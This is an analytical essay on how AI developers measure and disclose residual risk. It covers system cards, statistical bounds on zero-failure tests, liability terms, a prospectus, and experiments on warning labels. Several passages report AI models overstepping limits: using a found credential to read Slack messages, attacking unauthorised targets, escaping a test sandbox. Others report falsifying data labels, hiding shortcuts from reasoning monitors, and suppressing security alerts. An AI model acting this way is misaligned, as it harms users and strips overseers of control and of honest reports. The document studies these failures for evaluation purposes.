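The OpenAI cards report residual risk in the most usable units. For GPT-5.6, the company took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the final reply, had the new model write a replacement, and used an automated grader to look for content that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy, or about 86,000 per billion.

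This method comes much closer to real use than a set of trick questions does. To check it, OpenAI simulated an older model in the same way and compared the forecast with what that model had actually done. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rare kinds of content. OpenAI also disclosed that the forecast excludes conversations with images or other media, as well as users who do not let the company use their data to improve its models. Those users may use ChatGPT differently from others, so the figure could be too high or too low for them.

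The forecast showed a 40 percent rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. OpenAI judged the absolute rate low and said the model "meets our safety bar in this area". It did not state the bar alongside the result, so readers cannot tell from these figures whether the model met it or by how much.

xAI reports failures as a share of test cases, which is harder to interpret because it depends on how difficult the test is. Grok 4.20's failure rate varied from test to test, as with the reading tests that Zhao cites. Its violation rate was 0.00 on several thousand harmful chat requests and 0.01 when users added a jailbreak. On AgentHarm, which gives a model with tools openly malicious tasks such as fraud, the rate was 0.30 without any jailbreak. In a third test, instructions planted in outside material redirected the model 33 percent of the time.

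A rate reported as 0.00 has been rounded to two decimal places, so the actual rate could be anything below 0.005. If xAI used 3,000 test requests, up to 14 harmful answers would still appear as 0.00.

NVIDIA's unit is a score for each hazard:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency scores range from 1 to 4. The other four factors are each scored 0.5, 1 or 2, with the highest score for the worst case, such as harm that is permanent or very hard to detect. The total can range from 1 to 64.

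Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that could spread disinformation. The initial score of 49 falls to a residual score of 5 after NVIDIA blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast people can use the model, and adds a hidden watermark to its output. The example is a template and does not rate a real product. No combination of the listed scores gives exactly 49, but a score of 48 is possible and shows how the reduction works.

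A harm that is frequent (4), intermittent (1), instantaneous (2), very hard to detect (2) and random (2) would score 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48. If the filter makes the harm very infrequent (1), the usage limit slows its onset one step (1) and the watermark makes it easy to detect (0.5), the score falls to 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5. Most of this drop comes from the filter. If the filter only reduced the harm to "low probability" (2), the residual score would be 10, and at "medium probability" (3) it would be 15. The template has columns for each safeguard and its effect, but none for evidence that the safeguard works.

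The formula also measures severity only by how long a harm lasts and how quickly it begins, not by how many people it hurts. A permanent, sudden harm with a very low probability gets the same score as a brief, gradual one with a high probability if both are equally hard to detect and predict. Simkin and colleagues accept that the exact score "does not provide much insight" and use it to compare risks. The scores may help an engineering team decide what to fix next, but a customer cannot infer from a score of 5 that a harm is unlikely.

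### What a clean test can support

Developers often report that a model did something dangerous zero times. When a model has no failures in *n* independent trials, the 3/*n* rule gives an approximate 95 percent upper bound on its true failure rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

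After 300 trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on a model's failure rate is 1 percent, because a model that fails once in 100 tries would still pass all 300 about 5 percent of the time. To support a claim of "below 1 in 10,000", a developer needs 30,000 trials with no failures, but many safety tests have a few hundred trials.

For the Astra card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with Astra, a sample large enough to support a strong statistical claim. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 means the conduct is part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received any at level 4.

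For level 4, the 3/*n* bound is about 5.5 in 100,000 tasks, which would still allow roughly 550 cases in ten million tasks. At the level 3 rate of 0.063 percent, a company whose staff ran 100,000 such tasks a day would see about 63 cases a day. In one level 3 case, the user asked Astra only to investigate duplicate notifications, but it found a secret credential in a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

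All these figures depend on the monitor recognising misbehaviour and on the simulation resembling real work. OpenAI tested the second assumption by asking another model to pick the real record from a pair of real and simulated ones. The model mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from a perfect simulation. In 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work.

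A clean test result can mean little outside the situation in which it was obtained. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a decoy, a separate service that contained the answer but that the model had no permission to attack. Sol, at maximum reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4 percent of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary".

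The UK AI Security Institute then gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). It wrote malicious code for outside software projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's team had tested for nearly the same fault and found nothing. More runs of its exercise would have lowered the 3/*n* bound without revealing the problem.

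The institute's 12 percent result overstates the danger if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. The institute was still investigating this, and pointed out that in earlier real incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of the environment as simulated before they acted.

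Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that false labels would do, which gives a 3/*n* upper bound of 0.015 percent. Apollo did not regard these low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because it had only three days for testing and Astra often showed in its reasoning that it knew it was being tested. At the highest reasoning effort, it did so in about half the samples. In the formula from Ord and colleagues, the 20,000 runs reduce the risk given a sound analysis, while Apollo's doubts concern whether the analysis is sound.

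### Filters and persistent attackers

Tests of safeguards also have to account for attackers who try again. A filter that blocks 99 percent of harmful requests still lets through 100 of every 10,000. If one person makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent.

OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in part of its testing. In its tests of jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, a model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a fixed budget. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, also allowed repeated attempts when it tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent reads. Attacks on Astra had an estimated 8.5 percent chance of succeeding within 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27 percent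 for Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, which counted each query separately, Astra withstood 99.79 percent of the attacks. Both figures are valid, but someone who leaves an agent reading email all day needs the one that allows for repeated attempts.

OpenAI's claim that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block "roughly ten times" more potentially harmful activity than before is much less useful, because the remaining risk depends on how much the old safeguards blocked. The new ones would block half of this activity if the old ones blocked 5 percent, and nearly all of it if the old ones blocked 9.9 percent. The company also reported spending more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated searches for jailbreaks, which is evidence of effort but doesn't show how much risk remains.

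OpenAI's strongest argument for GPT-5.6's safety is that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, with safeguards at each one. Suppose an attacker has to get past three barriers that each stop 90 percent of attempts. If the barriers fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, but if every attempt that gets past one barrier also gets past the others, 100 in 1,000 succeed. The residual risk therefore depends heavily on whether the safeguards share a weakness. OpenAI's safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity, scans of its output and checks across conversations. Some of these should fail for different reasons.

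### Safeguards that depend on the model's reasoning

Several developers rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer, to detect misbehavior. A model that writes "the reviewer will not notice" is much easier to catch than one that does the same thing without writing about it. Anthropic's training errors suggest that a developer can accidentally damage this safeguard.

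Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Counting only the admitted shortcuts would have made the model look much safer. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

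OpenAI has found a similar weakness in Astra. It asked its models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters or thinking about something other than the question. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (fragments of words), GPT-5.5 followed the rule in 1.7 percent of cases, Sol in 16.1 percent and Astra in 60.9 percent. In one case, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. A model with that much control could write harmless reasoning while doing something harmful. OpenAI does not know what caused this weakness, but is fairly confident that it did not come from grading the reasoning during training.

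When told to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems undetected, Astra had some success at keeping the company's production monitors from sending the security team an urgent alert. A monitor built for the test, which could see both the model's actions and its reasoning, missed almost nothing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, so for now the danger may be limited to tasks it can do without much written reasoning.

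OpenAI decided to release Astra mainly because it misbehaves less often than Sol. That is a reasonable argument, but OpenAI's monitor judged the 34 flags by reading the model's reasoning, and a less transparent model gives a monitor less to find. Some of the 53 percent fall in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning instead of better behaviour. The tests that graded only actions, such as the one with the decoy, do not have this problem, and Astra improved on those too.

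### Assessments from outside

Since 2025 the documents have become much longer. In April 2025, Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had called Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager" and worrying. Google said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. The expert objected that versions adapted for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the base model. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Argon report, by contrast, has 217 pages in addition to a 14-page model card. In September OpenAI added appendices to the Astra card for two smaller models and for Dots, its always-on agents, which partly addresses the objection about variants.

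Mowshowitz approved of the Argon report's length but found it frustrating because he often could not tell what its scores meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest case was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers could prevent this by committing to one comparison model before testing.

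The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), awards developers points for disclosing particular facts. For the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* explains Google's score on each item. Google scored zero on disclosure of the five largest sources of data from its own products used to build its model. These scores are easy to check and hard to dispute, since a company either named the sources or did not. But the index measures disclosure, so a company that frankly describes poor safeguards could outscore one that describes good safeguards vaguely.

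Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* addresses residual risk more directly. He read system cards and reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, to see whether an outside reader could follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, a safeguard and an account of the remaining risk. He found that readers could trace the decision only partially. His review is qualitative, gives no scores and predates the 2026 cards.

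In the Astra card, OpenAI clearly states the measured behaviour (34 flags against 73) and its claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. It also explains the safeguard, which is to monitor every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI writes that its evaluations "make us confident in still deploying this model", but it does not say there how many flags, or how much less transparency, would have changed that decision.

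OpenAI deserves credit for correcting Astra's system card openly. Six days after releasing the model, it added a warning that the absence of failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Later in September it revised the model's health scores because it had set up the test incorrectly. A log at the top of the card lists both changes, so readers can see which version of the evidence they relied on.

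### Models that the cards leave out

System cards mostly describe released models with their safeguards on, but some of the most serious recent incidents involved models in other conditions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, one of the two had not yet been released. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, a reader who treated the residual risk of those products as OpenAI's total risk would have missed this incident.

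A single model can have more than one residual risk. Google at first limited Argon to vetted cyber defenders. It gave them and its internal teams a version without the cybersecurity restrictions, as Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports. Good test results for the restrictions don't apply to that version, and its risk depends on how carefully Google chooses and supervises the people who use it.

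The Astra card covers internal use more fully than most. Because Astra reached Critical, OpenAI's rules required safeguards inside the company as well. OpenAI encrypted the model's files, monitored all use of the model with tools, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. It also paused any work that did not comply. A model that OpenAI rated just below Critical would not automatically get these protections. OpenAI published the description when it released the model, after the internal use it covers.

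Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models but come out only every few months. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

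## Terms of use

A system card gives a model's users no guarantees. If a wrong answer costs a customer money, who pays depends first on the customer's contract with the developer, which for most people is the terms of use. The main developers have separate contracts for individuals and organisations.

### The main clauses

Under US law, an ordinary sale carries some implied warranties, which are promises that apply even if nobody states them, such as that a toaster will toast. A company that supplies a product "as is" withdraws these warranties, and the buyer takes the product with its faults. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, gives no warranties as far as the law allows, and specifically does not promise that the services will be accurate. Anthropic's consumer terms, dated 8 October 2025, specifically disclaim warranties of accuracy, reliability and security. A wrong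 answer doesn't break any promise in either contract.

OpenAI's users also agree not to treat the output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic warns that answers may be wrong even when their detail makes them look accurate. Its warning is better than most because it explains why users might miss an error.

The companies forbid some uses altogether. OpenAI forbids users to make important decisions about a person, including medical ones, using output about that person. Read literally, this could cover a parent who asks ChatGPT whether a child's fever needs a doctor, although OpenAI publishes its models' scores on health tests. Anthropic forbids users to rely on Claude to buy or sell securities.

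Under OpenAI's terms of use, users "must evaluate" output for accuracy before they use or share it. At five minutes per answer, someone who asks 30 questions a day would spend two and a half hours checking. For many questions, checking the answer properly means finding it without the chatbot.

### What a user can recover

The liability cap limits what the company pays if a user wins a claim anyway. Loyal Agents, a project on the duties AI agents should owe their users, collected several providers' terms in April 2026 and is the source for Google's cap.

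| Provider | Terms in force since | Cap | Free user | Subscriber who has paid $20 a month for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 January 2026 | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 |
| Anthropic | 8 October 2025 | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 | $120 |
| Google | 22 May 2024 | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $200 | $240 |

The cap applies to all claims combined. An OpenAI subscriber who loses $200 in March and another $200 in May can recover at most $240 of the $400.

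Businesses can lose far more relative to what they pay. If a company pays $50,000 a year under a cap of twelve months' fees and loses $2 million because of a wrong output, it can recover at most 2.5 percent of its loss. It might recover nothing if the $2 million was lost sales and its contract excluded lost profits and other indirect losses, as OpenAI's consumer terms do. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude direct losses as well, so the cap applies only to whatever liability remains.

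Each liability cap depends on what the user paid, which has little to do with how much harm a wrong answer can do. If someone on a free plan follows bad advice about a drug dose, the lowest cap applies, though a court may refuse to enforce it for an injury.

OpenAI's terms also make it hard for users to combine small claims. Users in the US agree to private arbitration instead of a trial unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account, and they give up class actions. They can still go to a small claims court, which is probably the most practical option for most people, because a $240 claim will rarely cover a lawyer's fees. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company handles them in batches of up to 50.

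Indemnity covers claims by outsiders. Suppose a freelance writer publishes a newsletter drafted by Claude that falsely accuses a restaurant of poisoning its customers. If the restaurant sues Anthropic, the writer has agreed to cover Anthropic's losses, including reasonable legal fees. The terms don't cap this amount, so a subscriber who could recover at most $120 from Anthropic might owe it hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's consumer terms require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations. Microsoft, like Anthropic, requires one from users of Copilot, according to Office Watch's *Six More Warnings Hidden in Copilot’s Legal Fine Print*.

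### "For entertainment purposes only"

In its terms of 24 October 2025 for individual users, Microsoft described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. Microsoft also told users not to rely on Copilot for important advice and to use it at their own risk.

The clause spread across social media in early April 2026. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasts it with Microsoft's pitch for Copilot as an indispensable co-worker. Microsoft replied that the wording was outdated and came from Copilot's time as part of the Bing search engine. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* reports that Microsoft agreed the terms needed updating.

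Some of the mockery was unfair. Critics contrasted the clause with the $30 monthly price of the business version, but the clause did not apply to organisations, as Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* explains.

The clause still redefined what Copilot was for, which went beyond a warning. If Copilot is for entertainment, bad tax advice results from misuse, not a fault in the product. A medical device manufacturer could not escape responsibility this way, because ISO 14971 covers foreseeable misuse. Microsoft had built Copilot into Windows 11 and its office software, so it could easily foresee that people would ask for serious advice.

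Under the same terms, people who use Copilot confirm that they have read and understood them. That version had been in force for more than five months before the clause drew wide attention, which suggests that very few users had read and understood the terms.

### When an agent acts without review

The duty to check output depends on a person reading it and then deciding what to do. An AI agent with access to someone's email, files or bank card can act before anyone reads its output. In Guide 51's terms, the user then loses a chance to avoid or limit the harm.

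Anthropic's consumer terms cover "Actions", which include handling software and data on the user's behalf. Users are responsible for all Actions and accept that these may not "operate as you intended". They also agree to check the accuracy of Actions independently. Users can do this with a draft email, but once the agent has sent the email, they can only find out what went wrong.

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and gets 1 percent of them wrong. A user who checks every action and catches 90 percent of the errors lets through one bad action every two days, while a user who checks nothing lets through five a day. The liability cap is the same for both. Spending one minute on each check would take more than eight hours a day, so a user who kept the promise in full would gain little from having an agent.

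Blame for failures involving AI tools is already open to interpretation. TechSpot reports at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business after engineers let an AI coding bot make changes without enough oversight. Amazon called the outages user error.

The word "agent" can also mislead, because a human agent, such as an estate agent, owes the client loyalty and care. Loyal Agents examined the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok and found that all four leave the risk of the software's actions with the user and accept no duty of loyalty. Paying for a subscription made no material difference. Under OpenAI's separate business agreement, the company and its customer "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors". A firm that builds a product on one of these models can still accept more responsibility towards its own customers, for example by promising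 to ask before the agent spends more than $100.

### Six services compared

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines how typical these clauses are. Most of the team work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. They read 21 documents containing the terms an EU consumer would accept for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, France's Le Chat and China's DeepSeek. They used the versions in place on 6 November 2025, which predate OpenAI's current terms.

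Two annotators read each service's terms separately and answered 59 questions about them, such as who is responsible for output and whether the provider guarantees quality. Their answers differed in 86 cases, about one in four, usually because one annotator had found something that the other had missed or read differently. A colleague with experience of legal texts settled the differences. The annotators were researchers using a checklist with sample clauses for each question, so an ordinary user has little chance of understanding the terms in full.

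All six providers disclaimed warranties and reserved the right to change the service without notice. The disclaimers applied to both paying and free users. None of the providers promised accuracy, performance or stability, or clearly described what the service does.

Users also had to make sure that output met the provider's rules, and could lose their accounts if it did not, although they had no control over how the model worked. OpenAI's separate *Europe Terms of Use*, for example, make users responsible for "Content", which includes the model's output, and require them to ensure that it breaks no law. This applies even though users did not write the output and could not see it in advance.

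Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms are potentially unfair under EU consumer law, which restricts contracts that are unclear or heavily one-sided. Only a court could decide whether they are unfair. The study also excludes anything that is not formally part of the contract, such as a system card, so its finding that providers say nothing about quality applies only to the contract. OpenAI publishes a great deal about the quality of its models, but outside the contract, where a customer could not sue over it.

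An earlier study of 13 providers, which Pandit and colleagues cite, examined whether competition would lead to fairer terms or whether a few powerful companies would all impose the clauses that suit them best. The later results suggest the second outcome. The size of providers' caps varies, but the differences are small compared with the losses users could suffer.

### One company, three documents

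On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. The form contains a prospectus for investors, the third audience to which Anthropic has described the risk from its models. The prospectus includes a section on "risk factors", which could reduce the value of the shares.

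Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of its filing's 335 pages, while SpaceX's fill 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's filing.

All three documents cover the risk that a model does something its user did not want.

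| Document | Main readers | How Anthropic describes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Customers, researchers and regulators | The risk from misalignment is "low" |
| Consumer terms, October 2025 | Each user, and whoever decides a dispute | Actions may not "operate as you intended", and the user is responsible for them |
| Prospectus, October 2026 | Investors | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" |

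The difference in tone comes mostly from what Anthropic stands to lose in each case. In a system card, a high rating could put off customers and oblige the company to add safeguards under its own policy, while a falsely low one could damage its reputation or violate some newer laws. Anthropic therefore has to commit to a level of risk and defend it.

Anthropic gains nothing by estimating the risk in its terms. If a user makes a claim, Anthropic benefits from being able to show that the user had accepted the possibility of error. A broad warning serves this purpose better than a precise one, because a user could argue that a precise warning did not cover their loss.

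The SEC does not vouch for the contents of a prospectus, as the cover states. But investors can sue a company for leaving out a material risk, and they don't have to prove that it meant to mislead them. Listing too many risks has little downside for the company, so companies list almost anything that could go wrong, usually without a probability. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of how risky the company is.

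The State of AI, a commentary site, argued before the filing that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial. This assumption makes some of the warnings read strangely. For example, Anthropic tells investors that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that this could harm its business.

The press focused on the statement that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is compatible with a rating of "low" because the prospectus covers AI in general, including future systems and those of other companies, while the rating covers Anthropic's current models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The prospectus would have been more informative if it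 had included a figure like that and the reasons for it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing was too mild. He objected that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and played down the danger "quite a lot". The reporters who called the risk factors extreme were comparing them with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz compared them with what Anthropic and its staff say elsewhere.

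The prospectus is more open than the other two documents about how each of them could fail. On safety testing, Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's statement that new capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Anthropic is admitting here to risk it has not modelled, but it does not estimate the size of that risk.

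IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic tells investors the clauses limiting its liability may not be "enforceable or adequate" after a serious incident. Customers might sue over an agent's actions even if they set up and supervised the agent themselves, and the possible harms include bodily injury and the release of hazardous substances. Anthropic's consumer terms acknowledge that some limits may not apply everywhere, but a user who reads that all use is "solely at your own risk" could easily conclude that a claim would be hopeless.

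The cap also binds only people who accepted the terms. If an agent released a toxic chemical from a factory, the neighbours would not have accepted them and could sue for their whole loss. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If neither Anthropic nor an insurer could pay in full, the people harmed would bear the rest of the loss.

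## Experiments on how warnings change users' reliance

Terms of use make users responsible for checking a chatbot's output, and the major chatbots show a short notice that they can make mistakes. These warnings help only if they make people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. If people doubt every answer equally, they reject good advice along with bad.

### Appropriate reliance

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, describe appropriate reliance as relying on the AI when it is correct and on yourself when it is not. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one.

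A warning can reduce overreliance and still leave people with more wrong answers. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a user who rejects one of its answers gives the opposite one.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 16 | 10 |
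| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 4 | 10 |
| Questions the user gets right | 80 | 74 |

With the warning, the user accepts 6 fewer wrong answers but rejects 12 more right ones, so the score falls from 80 to 74. Accepting every answer would have scored 80.

The warning's effect on the user's score depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the chatbot gets only 50 of the 100 questions right, and the user accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, the warning raises the user's score from about 58 to 65. At these acceptance rates, the warning helps whenever the chatbot is right less than two-thirds of the time.

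Whether a warning helps also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the table, the warning is worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is plausible for drug doses but not for film trivia.

### Notices that stay on the screen

The largest recent experiment tested warnings about flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation, with one of three messages:

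- The chatbot is AI, not human.
- It may agree with users even when they are wrong.
- It may do so, and this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither reliably changed how far people thought they had been in the right after the chatbot flattered them, or whether they meant to apologise or make amends.

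The team had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. The results rule out a benefit larger than that from the strongest warning for making amends. For people's belief that they were in the right, the confidence intervals for both stronger warnings extend to about 0.2, so a small benefit is still possible. The experiment also can't measure appropriate reliance directly, because a quarrel has no established correct answer to compare people's judgments with.

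Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review studies of whether users notice false answers. They report that when Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, the notice did not change how far the students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. They found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

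Bo and colleagues got a better result from a standing notice. They recruited 400 people online to solve logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. People answered each question alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

The researchers counted only cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. On the puzzles, people who saw the reminder did better than people who saw plain advice on both measures a good warning should improve. They followed right advice 71 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent, and resisted wrong advice 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent.

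The evidence that the reminder helped is thin. Bo and colleagues measured reliance as the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, and on the puzzles the reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62. Of the 12 such comparisons they made between plain advice and their three interventions, this was the only statistically significant one, and only narrowly. The reminder did not significantly improve either the ratio for the jars or the number of puzzles people finally got right.

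The other two measures came closer to the invented example. One highlighted doubtful words, and the other left out the final answer so that people had to work it out. On the puzzles, both made people resist wrong advice more often (62 and 63 percent). People also followed right advice less often (52 and 58 percent), though these drops could be due to chance.

### Uncertainty in the answer itself

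A warning can also be part of an individual answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had produced in 2023, half of them wrong. One of these groups saw the answers unchanged. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

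People who saw the first-person hedges agreed with the AI 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 80.9 percent for people who saw unhedged answers. They were also more accurate, at 72.8 percent compared with 63.9 percent. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without AI were 74.2 percent accurate, so the first-person hedges prevented most of the loss in accuracy from using an AI that was wrong half the time.

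Because the researchers assigned the hedges at random, they could also compare hedged and unhedged answers within each group. This exploratory analysis gives the share of questions people got right:

| Wording of the hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

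The first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held for a more accurate system, the hedge would help only if the system was right less than about 74 percent of the time. The limit for the impersonal hedge would be about 57 percent. If a system was right 95 percent of the time, first-person hedges placed at random would lower users' accuracy by about 2.4 points.

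A model that hedges mainly when it is wrong could do much better, because the 8.4-point gain would occur more often than the 3.0-point loss. The benefit depends on how well the model can detect its errors, and Kim and colleagues cite research showing that language models are often overconfident.

Word choice also has a large effect. *Relying on the Unreliable (2024)* tested how often people would rely on a model's answer after different opening phrases. They relied on it 4 percent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent after "I am certain it's". The figure was 68 percent after "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence. All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

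In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends first-person hedges such as "I am 60% confident that…" and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire. Kim and colleagues did not test numerical hedges.

A later experiment shows that such measures can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other groups saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on doubtful words.

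People who saw the highlighting agreed with the AI more often (73.0 percent compared with 67.4 percent), and the increase did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. They may have assumed that words without highlighting were confirmed. The scores for each step reduced the estimated chance that someone clicked a source link from 55.7 to 31.8 percent, and also reduced web searches. One participant had not checked because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

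The word-level scores came from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Those probabilities can be high when the medical information is wrong, so a user who understood the display perfectly could still be misled.

### Helping users check

Users need to know which answers to check and have an easy way to check them. Blanchard and colleagues report that people made better use of AI in three kinds of task when they received descriptions of where the system tended to fail. Such a description might be a notice that a tax chatbot often gets questions about foreign income wrong. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to record this sort of limitation, but a notice would put it where users would see it.

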